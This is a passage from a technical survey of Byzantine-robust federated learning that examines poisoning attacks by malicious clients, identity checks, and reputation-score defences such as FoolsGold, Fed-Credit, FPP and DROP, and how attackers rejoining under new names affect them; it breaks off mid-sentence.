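Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the general formula and stress that such a round voids the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model. Whether it does depends on the attack. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, designed an on-off attack in which malicious clients behave honestly except in the few rounds where they hold a majority. In those rounds, they send updates that push the model back to where training began. In a simulation with the same numbers as above, a method without their defence never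 got away from its starting point.

Larger samples make it unlikely that the server draws a malicious majority by chance. If the server draws one client per round and a quarter of all clients are malicious, the probability that it gets through 20 rounds without picking a malicious one is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a sample size that is large enough for a whole run. By their formula, a server that needs to be 99% sure of an honest majority in each of 1,000 rounds must sample 25 clients per round if 10% of all clients are malicious, and 85 if 25% are. These sizes are enough however many clients there are in total. A system like Google's Japanese keyboard run, with 6,500 devices per round, faces almost no risk of drawing a malicious majority by chance.

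Attackers may not leave the draw to luck, however. If clients decide for themselves when to connect, malicious ones can simply be present more often. Maric and Abbas put the expected malicious share of a round at

f × p_B / (f × p_B + (N − f) × p_H)

where f of the N clients are malicious, and p_B and p_H are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client take part. With 20 malicious clients among 200, always online while honest ones join one round in ten, this comes to 20/(20 + 18), or about 53%. The attackers make up a tenth of the membership and still have a majority in a typical round.

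### Surviving such a round

Malinovsky and colleagues limit how much any one round can change the model. In most rounds, each client sends only the difference between its gradients for the new model and the previous one. If this difference is longer than a limit, the server shortens it to that limit without changing its direction. The limit is proportional to the size of the model's last step, so even a sample made up entirely of attackers can alter training only slightly. Occasionally the server draws a larger sample, big enough to keep the share of attackers within what the method tolerates, and those clients compute gradients over all their data.

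Malinovsky and colleagues proved that this method converges even if the ordinary rounds use a single client. The server keeps no history for individual clients, so changing names does not weaken the defence unless the number of malicious identities grows. Allouah and colleagues object that when clients hold different data, the remaining error grows as the large rounds become rarer. The method also takes a lot of computation for neural networks because it uses full-data gradients. For these networks, Malinovsky and colleagues instead combined clipping with momentum, but gave no proof.

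*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) uses stored updates to restore the honest majority. The server keeps the latest running average from every client, shrinks it slightly each round, and applies the robust rule to all the averages, including those from clients it didn't sample that round. If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, they supply 5 of the 25 averages even in a round that samples only malicious clients.

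Otsuka and colleagues proved that their method, DeMoA, works at any sampling rate if the share of malicious clients stays below a limit, which can be very low. In their simplified case with α = 1, the limit is about 0.19% when a tenth of the clients take part in each round. Putting α = 0.01 into the same formula raises the limit to about 18.5%. Their simulations used 20% malicious clients and a 10% sampling rate. DeMoA had the highest accuracy in most of them but did poorly with some aggregation rules.

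Unlike clipping, this defence depends on a stable list of clients. Suppose the five malicious clients leave and rejoin under new names, and the server keeps their old entries. They now hold 10 of 30 entries, then 15 of 35 after a second return and 20 of 40 after a third. The abandoned entries fade towards zero, but even entries of zero pull the median towards zero. To prevent this, the server must delete the entries of clients that have left for good, but it cannot easily distinguish these clients from honest ones that are offline.

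## Simulated attacks by expelled clients that reconnect

Szeląg, Chin and Yip introduced the term "reconnecting malicious clients" in a 2025 survey, *Adaptive Adversaries in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In most earlier work, adaptive attackers tuned a single attack, for instance by balancing the harm a poisoned update does against how unusual it looks. Reconnecting clients switch to a different attack after the server disconnects them. In the survey's simulation, they reconnected at a fixed point in training, and the shared model's accuracy fell significantly.

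Later in 2025 the three researchers and Lauren Ansell rebuilt that simulation with more active attackers and added a defence. Their second paper (Szeląg and colleagues) contains the most direct test so far of what happens when expelled clients return.

### From crude noise to a stealthy attack

The simulation had one server and 20 clients, which trained a small neural network to predict from survey answers whether a person had diabetes. Each client held about 3,500 of the 70,692 responses, which came from a 2015 health survey in the United States. Training ran for 50 rounds. The server combined the clients' updates with Krum in one set of runs and with the trimmed mean in the other.

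When the malicious clients first connected, they sent random noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Such noise does a lot of damage if it gets through, but it is easy to spot because honest updates to a small network are mostly far smaller. Once the server detected and disconnected a malicious client, it reconnected immediately and switched to an attack called A Little Is Enough, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. In this attack, the malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and all send a value a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. Szeląg and colleagues set that number to at most 0.9. If the honest updates average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, the attackers can send 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. If the updates are normally distributed, about 18% of honest values are even lower, so −1.7 does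 not stand out.

The table gives the accuracy of the shared model with and without the defence, a cryptographic identity check that kept expelled clients from reconnecting.

| Aggregation rule | Average over the run, no identity check | Final, no identity check | Final, with identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.678 | 0.505 | 0.74 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.746 |

Half of the people in this dataset have diabetes or prediabetes, so guessing would score 0.5. Without the identity check, the model trained with Krum ended up barely better than guessing. It partly recovered after each wave of attacks, but to a lower level every time. With the trimmed mean, no recovery lasted. The difference between the final scores of 0.505 and 0.581 is probably weak evidence of which rule copes better, because the two averages are almost identical and the final score depends on how recently the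 attackers had returned.

With the identity check, training with Krum was steady from the start. Training with the trimmed mean fluctuated at first because that method missed some of the malicious clients, then settled once the server had expelled them.

### How much of the gain comes from the identity check

The malicious clients used the stealthy attack only after reconnecting, so they never used it when the identity check kept them out. The accuracies of 0.74 and 0.746 thus show that detection and a permanent ban together stop clients that begin with conspicuous noise. These results don't cover attackers that use the stealthy attack from the first round. The server might never detect such attackers, and the identity check only blocks clients that the server has already expelled.

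Such a run would also have shown how much of the damage came from reconnecting and how much from the second attack. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed worker momentum as a remedy for small biases that add up. It might have limited the harm from the second attack even if the clients had been free to reconnect, but Szeląg and colleagues did not test it.

They also don't explain how the server decided whom to expel. Krum selects one of the 20 updates and rejects the other 19, most of which should come from honest clients. If the trimmed mean cuts a fifth of the values from each end, it discards 8 of 20 values for every parameter even when every client is honest. With either rule, the server needs a further criterion to decide when a rejected update justifies expulsion, and the results depend on how well that criterion separates malicious clients from honest ones.

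The paper also does not report the number of malicious clients. Researchers commonly allow for any number below half, which would be up to nine of the 20 clients here, but Krum's guarantee covers at most eight. If there were nine, Krum's failure could be partly due to the number of attackers rather than their reconnecting. The paper reports no repeated runs either, so it is hard to say how much the figures would vary by chance, but the drop from about 0.74 to near 0.5 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

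### Identity-based identification

The defence is an identity-based identification scheme, in which a participant's name, such as an email address, serves as its public key. An issuer computes the matching secret key, and the participant proves that it has this key without revealing it. In ordinary public-key cryptography, the public key is a long random-looking number, and someone has to certify whose it is.

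Szeląg and colleagues chose a scheme called TNC-IBI, after the Tan–Ng–Chin signature on which it builds. Chia, Chin and Yip (2021), in *A Pairing-Free Identity-Based Identification Scheme with Tight Security Using Modified-Schnorr Signatures*, designed it for small devices such as wireless sensors. It relies on a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can compute gᵃ from g and a, but nobody can feasibly work back from gᵃ to a. Its four algorithms are:

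1. **Setup.** The issuer picks a secret number a, the master secret key, and publishes the master public key, which consists of g, y₁ = gᵃ and y₂ = y₁ᵃ.
2. **Extract.** To make a key for the name ID, the issuer picks a random number r and computes U = gʳ and V = y₁ʳ. It puts ID, U and V through a hash function, which turns them into a number x that nobody can steer. The client's secret key is s = r + ax.
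3. **Prove.** The client picks a new random number t and sends the verifier U, V and T = gᵗ. This message is the commitment. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the client answers with e = t + cs.
4. **Verify.** The verifier computes x from ID, U and V, and accepts the client if gᵉ = T × (U × y₁ˣ)ᶜ.

The check works because U × y₁ˣ equals gʳ⁺ᵃˣ, which is gˢ, so both sides equal gᵗ⁺ᶜˢ. The random t hides s from anyone who sees the answer, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old answer because the next challenge will be different. A client that can answer two different challenges for the same T must know s, because s is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the challenges.

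A toy version uses g = 2 and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 exponents, so exponents can be reduced to their remainders after division by 11.

- The issuer picks a = 3 and publishes y₁ = 2³ = 8, along with y₂.
- For one client it picks r = 4, which gives U = 2⁴ = 16. Suppose the hash comes out as x = 5. The secret key is s = 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, which reduces to 8.
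- The client picks t = 6 and sends T = 2⁶ = 64, which reduces to 18. The verifier sends the challenge c = 7. The client answers e = 6 + 7 × 8 = 62, which reduces to 7.
- The verifier computes 2⁷ = 128, which reduces to 13. On the other side, U × y₁ˣ = 16 × 8⁵ reduces to 3, and 18 × 3⁷ also reduces to 13, so it accepts.

Real implementations use numbers of about 256 bits, which makes guessing s infeasible. Chia and colleagues proved that impersonating a client is about as hard as telling g raised to the power a² from a random value given only g and gᵃ, a standard problem in cryptography.

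The scheme requires little computation or communication. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer, Chia and colleagues measured 1.4 milliseconds to produce a proof and 4.4 milliseconds to verify one. Each identification takes 160 bytes of communication. Szeląg and colleagues used a different elliptic curve, so their figures may differ somewhat, but the overhead should be negligible compared with a round of training.

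### What stops a client from choosing a new name

A client uses TNC-IBI to prove that it holds the key for a certain name. Whether it could also get a key for another name depends on the issuer. In the design by Chia and colleagues, the issuer is a trusted key centre and the names are "publicly verifiable", so others can check whom or what they belong to. One example is a sensor's hardware address. The device at the entrance to the network checks that this address has permission to connect before running the protocol. Chia and colleagues also suggest that the sensor's manufacturer could issue the key and store it in a component that is hard to copy.

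In the federated learning version, the server acts as both issuer and verifier. Szeląg and colleagues published logs of one client joining, which show the following exchange:

1. The client announces its identity, a string that begins with 909bbfae.
2. The server sends the client a secret key for that identity, together with the master public key.
3. The client acknowledges the keys and sends its commitment.
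4. The server sends a challenge, and the client returns the solution.
5. The server records that the client has authenticated successfully and sends it the model for round 1.

The client receives the key in the same session in which it has to prove that it holds the key. On a first connection, the proof therefore shows only that the server is still talking to whoever it just sent the key to. The identity string has the format of a version 4 UUID, a random identifier that a computer can generate by the million in a short time. Nothing in the logs indicates that the server checks the string against a list of approved clients or asks for evidence of who is behind it. An expelled client could apparently generate another string, receive another key and pass the same test.

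The simulated attackers came back under identities the server had already recorded, so the server rejected them. A list of banned identifiers would presumably have produced the same accuracy against these attackers, without any cryptography. Identification schemes are meant to stop people from impersonating others, but an expelled client only needs to avoid being recognised. The cryptography would still be useful against a malicious client that poisons the model under an honest client's name and gets the honest client banned.

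Szeląg and colleagues assume that identities are hard to replace, which could be true in the cloud environments they have in mind. If a cloud provider vouched for each client's account, and opening another account required real money or documents, the server could tie its keys to accounts and a banned client would struggle to return. But then the provider's check would keep the attacker out, and the identification scheme would only carry the result of that check to the server. The provider would be the identity authority that Douceur called for. A later experiment tests credentials from such an outside issuer.

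In any identity-based scheme, the issuer knows every secret key, a problem known as key escrow. If the server also issues the keys, it could impersonate any of its clients, so a client it accuses of poisoning cannot use the authentication records to show that it was framed. A separate issuer would at least take this power away from the server.

*IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, and its abstract still describes the method as "effectively preventing previously disconnected malicious clients from re-entering the system". No independent replication or direct follow-up seems to have appeared in 2026. The code is public, so it should not be difficult to make the simulated attackers generate a new identifier each time they reconnect.

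### When the server bans the wrong client

Identities that are hard to replace also make mistaken bans permanent, and even an accurate detector makes many mistakes over a long run. Suppose it wrongly flags each honest client in 1% of rounds, independently from round to round. If one flag triggers a ban, the server will have expelled about 40% of the honest clients after 50 rounds. Waiting for three flags reduces that to about 1.4%, but it also lets a malicious client send at least three poisoned updates before the server expels it.

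Wrongful bans can also eliminate the honest majority. If 8 of 20 clients are malicious and the server expels four honest clients before it catches any malicious ones, eight of each remain, and no aggregation rule can protect the model. The simulation results do not include the number of honest clients expelled. Every client had an equal share of one dataset, so the results also reveal little about the clients most at risk of a wrongful ban, those whose data differ from everyone else's. Their updates look unusual round after round, so requiring three flags before a ban would not protect them.

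*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) lets a client's rating recover. Its clients are vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise road conditions from camera images, and the attackers relabel uneven roads as smooth. The server lowers a vehicle's rating when its update looks poisoned, raises it when the update looks clean, and excludes the vehicle once the rating falls below a threshold. If the steps up and down were equal, the rating of an honest vehicle that looked suspicious in 30% of rounds would tend to rise over time, while that of a vehicle that looked suspicious in 70% would fall. *FedTrident* adapts the size of the steps, but the principle is the same. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server is less likely to select clients with low scores but does not ban them, and their scores can recover.

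The later a malicious client is banned, the more it poisons the model, and expelling it does not undo the damage. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore remove the excluded vehicle's past contributions through machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. They report that the repaired model performs about as well as one that was never attacked.

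*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses fewer resources, since it needs only the models that clients sent in the last round before the repair. It compares the malicious clients' models with the honest clients' models, sets the large weights that differ most to zero, and then trains for a few more rounds. This again depends on detection, because the server has to know which models came from malicious clients. The method also assumes that most clients are honest.

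Romandini and colleagues also point out that attackers can trigger such repairs repeatedly, so that the model keeps losing what it has learned and never settles. A client that can rejoin under a new name is well placed to do this, because every expulsion starts another repair. *FedUP* limits how often the repair can run, which keeps training going, but an attacker that returns before the next repair is allowed can leave its changes in the model until then.

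## Simulations of scores kept over many rounds

The vehicle ratings in FedTrident are one of many defences that keep a score for every client and raise or lower it over many rounds. Researchers have simulated such scores since at least 2018, nearly always with a fixed list of clients. The results show how well a score separates malicious clients from honest ones when every client keeps the same name. How much a client gains by rejoining under a new name depends on each system's rules, especially the score it gives newcomers.

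### How a server builds a score

In general, the server goes through four steps:

1. It judges the update that client i sent in round t and expresses the judgement as a number qᵢ(t), for instance 1 if the update passes a filter and 0 if it fails. Some systems combine several judgements, such as *FLARE* (2025), which also considers how regularly a client responds.
2. It adds the judgement to the client's record. A common choice is a moving average, sᵢ(t) = λ sᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − λ) qᵢ(t), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly old judgements fade.
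3. It acts on the score. It may weight each update by the client's share of all scores, pick clients with high scores more often, or exclude those below a threshold.
4. It gives every client without a record a newcomer score.

With λ = 0.9, one failed update lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81. A client that passes the filter in 80% of rounds ends up with a score near 0.8, wherever it started. However, the newcomer score still has a weight of 12% after 20 rounds. The record can be stored in the server's memory or in a smart contract, which affects who can edit it but not how the score works.

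In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) describe their score as an estimate of how often a robust filter accepts a client's updates. Such an average evens out the filter's random errors, much as worker momentum evens out noise, but it can't correct a mistake the filter makes every time. They therefore object that earlier systems may give high scores to attackers whose updates the filter never catches.

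### FoolsGold compares accumulated updates

Most early defences worked only if the attackers were in the minority. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) instead assumes that an attacker can create any number of identities and get past any account verification.

Their first experiment had ten honest clients, each with images of a single handwritten digit. One malicious client, whose images of 1s were labelled 7, made the shared model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96.2%, because together they outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell by 1.4 percentage points, so a user might not have noticed the attack.

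Sybils that share a goal send updates that point in similar directions, while the updates of honest clients with different data are more varied. FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues built on this observation, works as follows:

1. For each client, the server adds up all the updates it has received so far.
2. It compares these sums for every pair of clients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Parameters with more influence on the model's output can count for more.
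3. If an honest client happens to resemble a Sybil, the server reduces the similarity it holds against the honest client. It can tell which of the two is more suspicious because the Sybil resembles some other client even more closely.
4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and divides the results by the largest of them, so that at least one client has a value of 1.
5. It replaces each value a by ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This gives no weight to clients with values below about 0.38 and full weight to those above about 0.62.

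Suppose the Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and the honest client with the 1s has a similarity of 0.3 to them. Step 3 lowers the 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3/0.98, or about 0.09. The honest client then has a value of about 0.91 and each Sybil a value of about 0.02. With a weight of 0.02 each, 990 Sybils would still have a combined weight of about 20, twice that of ten honest clients. Step 5 reduces the Sybils' weight to zero. When Fung and colleagues left this step out, an attack with 990 Sybils succeeded.

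Adding up each client's updates over many rounds makes Sybils easier to recognise when their updates are noisy. If every Sybil sends the same poisoned part of length 1 each round, plus independent noise of length 3, the cosine similarity between two Sybils in a single round is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the poisoned parts add up to a length of 100 but the noise only to about 30, so the similarity of the sums is 100²/(100² + 30²), or about 0.92.

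Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, with 10 to 50 honest clients. The attackers flipped labels, using from one identity to 990 Sybils, which made up 99% of all clients. FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers varied how much the clients' data overlapped, five Sybils never succeeded on more than 1% of their targets in the digit and face tests.

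Most of these tests ran without the accumulated history. Fung and colleagues tested the history separately, using five Sybils that trained on one example at a time and so sent very noisy updates. FoolsGold stopped these Sybils only when it used the history.

FoolsGold is weak against a lone attacker because no other client resembles it, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum. Sybils that know the method can also send poisoned updates only when their similarity to one another is low. At the strictest setting tested, this took at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data, which made the attack harder but still possible. The peer-reviewed version appeared as *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020). A later controlled comparison found that FoolsGold fails against Sybils with more varied updates.

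A client that rejoins under a new name restarts its accumulated sum from zero. In the noise example, Sybils that did this every round would stay at a similarity of about 0.1 and keep their full weight. Fung and colleagues assumed that attackers could create identities freely, but they tested many identities at once, not in succession.

### Credibility as a weight in the average

Two other early systems weighted the average by credibility scores instead of the number of training examples. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data* (Zhai, Ren and colleagues, 2021) introduced BRCA, in which every client first gives the server a small sample of its data. In each round, the server measures two errors for each client. The first is the error of the client's model on that client's sample. The second is the error a neural network trained to reproduce honest updates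 makes when reproducing the client's update, which is large if the update differs from the honest ones.

The server turns each error into a score exp(−2z), where z is how far the error is above the average, measured in units of the spread among clients. A client whose error is one unit below average scores about 55 times as high as a client whose error is one unit above. Credibility is a weighted mean of the two scores, and the server gives no weight in that round to any client with below-average credibility. Unless all scores are equal, this rule discards some updates even if every client is honest.

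Zhai and colleagues used 100 clients for handwritten digits and ten for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A fifth of the clients were malicious and sent constant values, reversed updates or updates with added noise. On CIFAR-10, when every client had photographs of all ten classes, BRCA was about 71–72% accurate and Krum about 70%. When each client had only one class, Krum's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, and BRCA's fell to 43–53%.

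Part of BRCA's lead over Krum comes not from credibility but from an extra step, absent in Krum, that trains the shared model directly on the clients' samples after averaging. Zhai and colleagues report that this step alone improved accuracy by 25–35% with one class per client.

BRCA also lacks the second of the four steps. It recalculates credibility from scratch in every round, so a client has no bad record to escape by taking a new name, although a renamed client must submit a new data sample. A client that flips labels could presumably submit a sample with the same wrong labels, and its poisoned model would do well on that sample. None of the simulated attackers tried this.

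Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-Credit*, did keep a record. Every client starts with a credibility of 1. After each round, the server measures the cosine similarity between the client's model and the new shared model and mixes it into the old credibility. It then subtracts the lowest credibility from all of them. Client i's weight in the next average is

wᵢ = (1 − α)/n + α τᵢ/(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

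where τᵢ is its credibility, n is the number of clients and α grows with the number of rounds. With the published settings, α exceeds 99% by the fourth round, so credibility soon determines almost the whole weight.

The subtraction works well against an obvious attacker. If four clients have credibilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.20, subtracting 0.20 leaves the first three with about a third of the weight each and the fourth with none. But if all four are honest and have credibilities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, they get 50%, 33%, 17% and 0% of the credibility weight, although their credibilities hardly differ.

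Chen and colleagues tested *Fed-Credit* in simulations with ten clients, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In some runs, up to three clients sent constant, random or reversed parameters. In others, up to four flipped labels. With three clients reversing their parameters on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, *Fed-Credit* reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the median and 10% for plain averaging. On the digits, the median often did about as well as *Fed-Credit*.

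According to the abstract, the method beat the best earlier method by 19.5% and 14.5% against two kinds of label flipping by four clients, again on uneven CIFAR-10 data. In the paper's results table, however, Multi-Krum was only 4 to 5 percentage points behind in both cases. The method also needs most clients to be honest, because it compares each client with a shared model that the malicious clients contribute to.

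### Scoring whole rounds instead of single updates

FoolsGold, BRCA and *Fed-Credit* all require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. FPP, the method in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, which first appeared at a conference in 2024, gets around this by judging whole rounds. Every client starts with the maximum reputation of 1. In the main simulation, which had 12 clients, a round went as follows:

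1. The server drew nine clients, favouring those with higher reputations. They tested the current shared model on their own data and reported the loss, a measure of its error.
2. If the average loss was more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restored the approved model and multiplied the reputation of everyone who had trained in the previous round by 0.85.
3. Otherwise it approved the new model and multiplied those reputations by 1.2, up to the maximum of 1.
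4. The six clients with the highest losses trained next, since they had the most room for improvement.

The 12 clients learned to sort artificial data with ten features into six classes. One client was malicious and sent either random noise or its honest update with the direction reversed. Against the noise, FPP and the trimmed mean both reached an accuracy near 80%, while the median stayed around 60% and plain averaging failed. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while those of honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above.

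Judging whole rounds also penalizes honest clients that happen to be in the same round as an attacker. If the server picked six of the 12 clients at random each round, an honest client would share about 45% of its rounds with a single attacker. With two attackers, it would share about 73% of its rounds with at least one of them. FPP depends on the attackers' reputations falling faster than everyone else's, which worked with a single attacker that misbehaved every time.

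The server also relies on losses that clients report themselves. Suppose the true loss is still 1.0, and eight clients report it correctly but a malicious ninth reports 4.0. The average rises to 1.33, so the server discards a good model and penalises the clients who trained it. The simulations didn't test this attack, because the simulated attackers tampered only with their updates.

### The arithmetic of penalty and recovery

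In a rule like FPP's, the ratio of penalty to recovery determines how much misconduct a client can afford. Take a milder version that multiplies the score by 0.9 after a bad round and by 1.05 after a good one, again with a maximum of 1. To make up for one bad round, a client needs

ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.05) ≈ 2.16

good ones. Its score therefore falls in the long run only if the server judges more than 1/3.16, or about 32%, of its rounds to be bad. An attacker that poisons one round and behaves well for the next three is safe: 0.9 × 1.05³ is more than 1, so its score is back at the maximum before it attacks again. It never falls below 0.9.

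The same threshold applies to honest clients, so the milder rule would be a mistake in FPP's simulation. An honest client picked at random with the others would share 45% of its rounds with the attacker, and its score would fall until the server had largely stopped selecting the attacker. FPP's own settings of 0.85 and 1.2 raise the threshold to about 53%, which protects honest clients but also lets an attacker poison every second round. The attacker's score would then alternate between 0.85 and 1, the same range in which the honest clients finished.

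FPP has no cut-off score, but other systems do. If the server excludes any client whose score falls below 0.5, then under the milder rule a new client that starts at 1 and misbehaves every round is excluded after its seventh bad round, when its score drops from 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 to 0.48. An attacker that can re-register at will can therefore poison every round, whereas one that has to keep its identity can poison at most about 32% of its rounds indefinitely.

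With a stricter cut-off of 0.8, a malicious client would get only three bad rounds from each new identity, but three misjudgements in a row would exclude an honest client with a perfect record.

### DROP counts penalty points

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with three parts. In the first, the server sorts the round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. The second part, activity monitoring, counts each client's penalty points, starting from 0. Each round, a client in the suspicious cluster gains p points, and any other client loses r points, down to a minimum of 0. While a client has any points, the server leaves its updates out of the average, even in rounds where they look harmless. The server can also permanently ban clients that reach a certain number of points.

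The points matter most in rounds where the random sample contains a malicious majority, because the honest clients then form the smaller cluster. Syros and colleagues estimate that this happens in about a third of rounds if 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20. Their estimate is too high, since counting the possible samples gives about 10%, but a defence without memory would still favour the malicious cluster in those rounds.

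Honest clients can lose many rounds under this rule. Suppose p is 3, r is 1, and clustering wrongly flags an honest client in 10% of rounds. The client gains an average of 0.3 points per round and can lose a point only in the 90% of rounds in which it isn't flagged. Gains and losses balance if it has points one third of the time, so it loses a third of its contributions. At an error rate of 25% or more, its points would grow without limit.

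The third part of the defence deals with poisoning that the other two miss. The server generates artificial inputs, records how the accepted clients' models respond to them, and trains a clean copy of the shared model to give the same responses. A lighter version called DROPlet omits this step.

Syros and colleagues ran simulations with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, 100 on handwritten characters and 150 on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs. Either 20% or 40% of the clients were malicious, and they tried to plant a backdoor that made the model misread images of one class if these contained a small pattern. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the results depended heavily on how many poisoned images the attackers used, given here as a percentage of the clean ones:

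| Defence | Backdoor success, 1.25% poisoned | Backdoor success, 2.5% poisoned | Accuracy on clean images, 1.25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| FoolsGold | 83.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| DROPlet | 91.3% | 0.1% | 87.5% |
| DROP | 1.3% | 1.1% | 76.1% |

Clustering and penalty points alone stopped the attack at 2.5% but were useless at 1.25%, where the poisoned updates looked much like honest ones. This fits Bouchiha and Blanc's objection, since a record doesn't help if the judgements in it are wrong. The full defence stopped both attacks but lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. On the handwritten characters, it lowered accuracy by almost nothing.

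These figures come from clients with similar data. When the clients' CIFAR-10 data differed, the backdoor succeeded 81–93% of the time even against the full defence. FoolsGold's poor results are also less surprising given that it was designed for clients whose data differ widely.

### What a new name is worth

None of these simulations included a client that was caught and came back under a new name, but their rules imply what it would gain. The table assumes late arrivals get the same starting score as the original clients. It also includes two systems from 2026 that treat newcomers differently.

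| System | Newcomer score | What re-registration gains a caught attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | None; the record starts with the first update | Erases the accumulated evidence of similarity |
| BRCA | None; credibility is new every round | Nothing, as there is no record to escape |
| Fed-Credit | 1 | Replaces a credibility near 0 with the full starting value |
| FPP | 1, the maximum | Restores a normal chance of selection |
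| DROP | 0 points, the best possible | Immediate return to the average |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 0.5 | A higher training weight, but limited rights for 100 cycles |
| VARS-FL | 0 | Little, as only random draws select clients without a record |

In FPP, for instance, an attacker with a reputation of 0.05 would have about a 7% chance of being among the nine clients drawn, if the other clients' reputations were near 1 and the server drew clients one by one. Under a new name, its chance would be 75%. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, newcomers must be worse off than established participants. *Fed-Credit*, FPP and *DROP* instead start every client at a score that an honest client can at best keep.

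OpenCLAW-Nexus, which Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested on 1,000 cloud machines, is a compromise. A node's score is roughly the share of its recent contributions that other nodes judged useful. Each node starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so its first score is 0.5. In the test, the scores of honest nodes rose above 0.85 and those of unreliable nodes fell below 0.40, so an unreliable node would raise its score by re-registering. A single bad round would then lower it to 0.33. But a node that took a new name every round would always train with a score of 0.5, which would give it 59% of the weight of an honest node with a score of 0.85 and the same amount of data.

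New identities in OpenCLAW-Nexus also wait 100 cycles before they may coordinate the averaging or vote on important changes, but the wait doesn't stop them from sending updates. A node that leaves and returns under its old name within 100 cycles keeps its score.

*VARS-FL* (2026), a method for selecting useful clients, is the strictest with newcomers. It multiplies the average quality of a client's last five contributions by ln(1 + k), where k is the number of rounds the client has taken part in. At equal quality, a client that has taken part 50 times scores 5.7 times as high as one that has taken part once. A client without a record scores 0 and can be selected only for the places that the server fills at random. A client that rejoins under a new name therefore loses the benefit of its long record, but an attacker that keeps its name gains an advantage over honest newcomers.

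Few of these papers discuss identity. *DROP* fixes the set of malicious clients for the whole run, which implicitly assumes that attackers keep their names. The papers on BRCA, *Fed-Credit* and FPP don't mention the problem and use a fixed list of clients. Bouchiha and Blanc let participants join and leave, but the threats they list are poisoning and free-riding (collecting rewards without doing the work). Only Fung and colleagues and Jia and colleagues explicitly allow attackers to create new identities, and Jia and colleagues' Sybil test concerned votes on the model, not poisoned updates.

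Lowering the newcomer score is easy but has side effects. FPP's score could not start at 0, because multiplying 0 by 1.2 leaves it at 0. Under the milder rule with a cut-off of 0.5, a newcomer score of 0.55 would mean that a malicious client with a fresh identity is excluded after one bad round instead of seven. But an honest newcomer would need 13 good rounds to reach the maximum, and would be excluded if it were misjudged in its first round.

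## Simulations with clients that change behaviour, drop out or hold unusual data

Reputation scores work best when attackers poison every round and honest clients respond every round and hold similar data. The scores are more likely to be wrong about an attacker that behaves well most of the time, or an honest client that has a poor connection or data that few others hold. Some studies have simulated such clients. For studies that haven't, the published formulas often indicate how the score would treat them.

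### How FLARE scores a client

The defence in *FLARE*, from November 2025, judges each client by three measures:

1. Consistency is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a running average of its own past updates. The server smooths this value over time, giving the old value 70% of the weight.
2. The anomaly score depends on how far the update lies from the round's average, in standard deviations. It is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls exponentially, reaching 0.37 at a distance of 4.5.
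3. Temporal behaviour depends 70% on how often the client has taken part recently and 30% on how steady its response times are.

The server combines the three scores with weights that change during training. The anomaly score counts for more in early rounds, when honest updates vary widely, and consistency counts for more later. The server gives full weight to clients whose combined score reaches a threshold, excludes those below half the threshold, and gives those in between a reduced weight. The threshold starts at 0.5, rises as the model settles, and falls when many clients look suspicious. If 20% look suspicious early in training, it drops to 0.4. Lowering the threshold protects honest clients from mass exclusion, but an attacker with many identities could make some of them look suspicious to lower it for the others.

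The anomaly formula cannot work as written, because the distance adds up over all the model's parameters. The smallest model in the study has 431,000 parameters, so a typical honest update would lie at a distance of about 656, far above 2.5. The code presumably rescales the distance.

Every client starts with a reputation of 0.5. It gains 0.05 after good behaviour and loses 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so three good rounds make up for one suspicious round. By the same calculation as for FPP's penalties, a client's reputation falls in the long run only if the server flags more than a quarter of its rounds.

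The adaptive attackers in the simulation behaved well in 70% of rounds and poisoned the other 30%, just above that limit. Suppose the steps apply only when a client takes part, and the server catches every poisoned round. The attacker's reputation then changes by an average of

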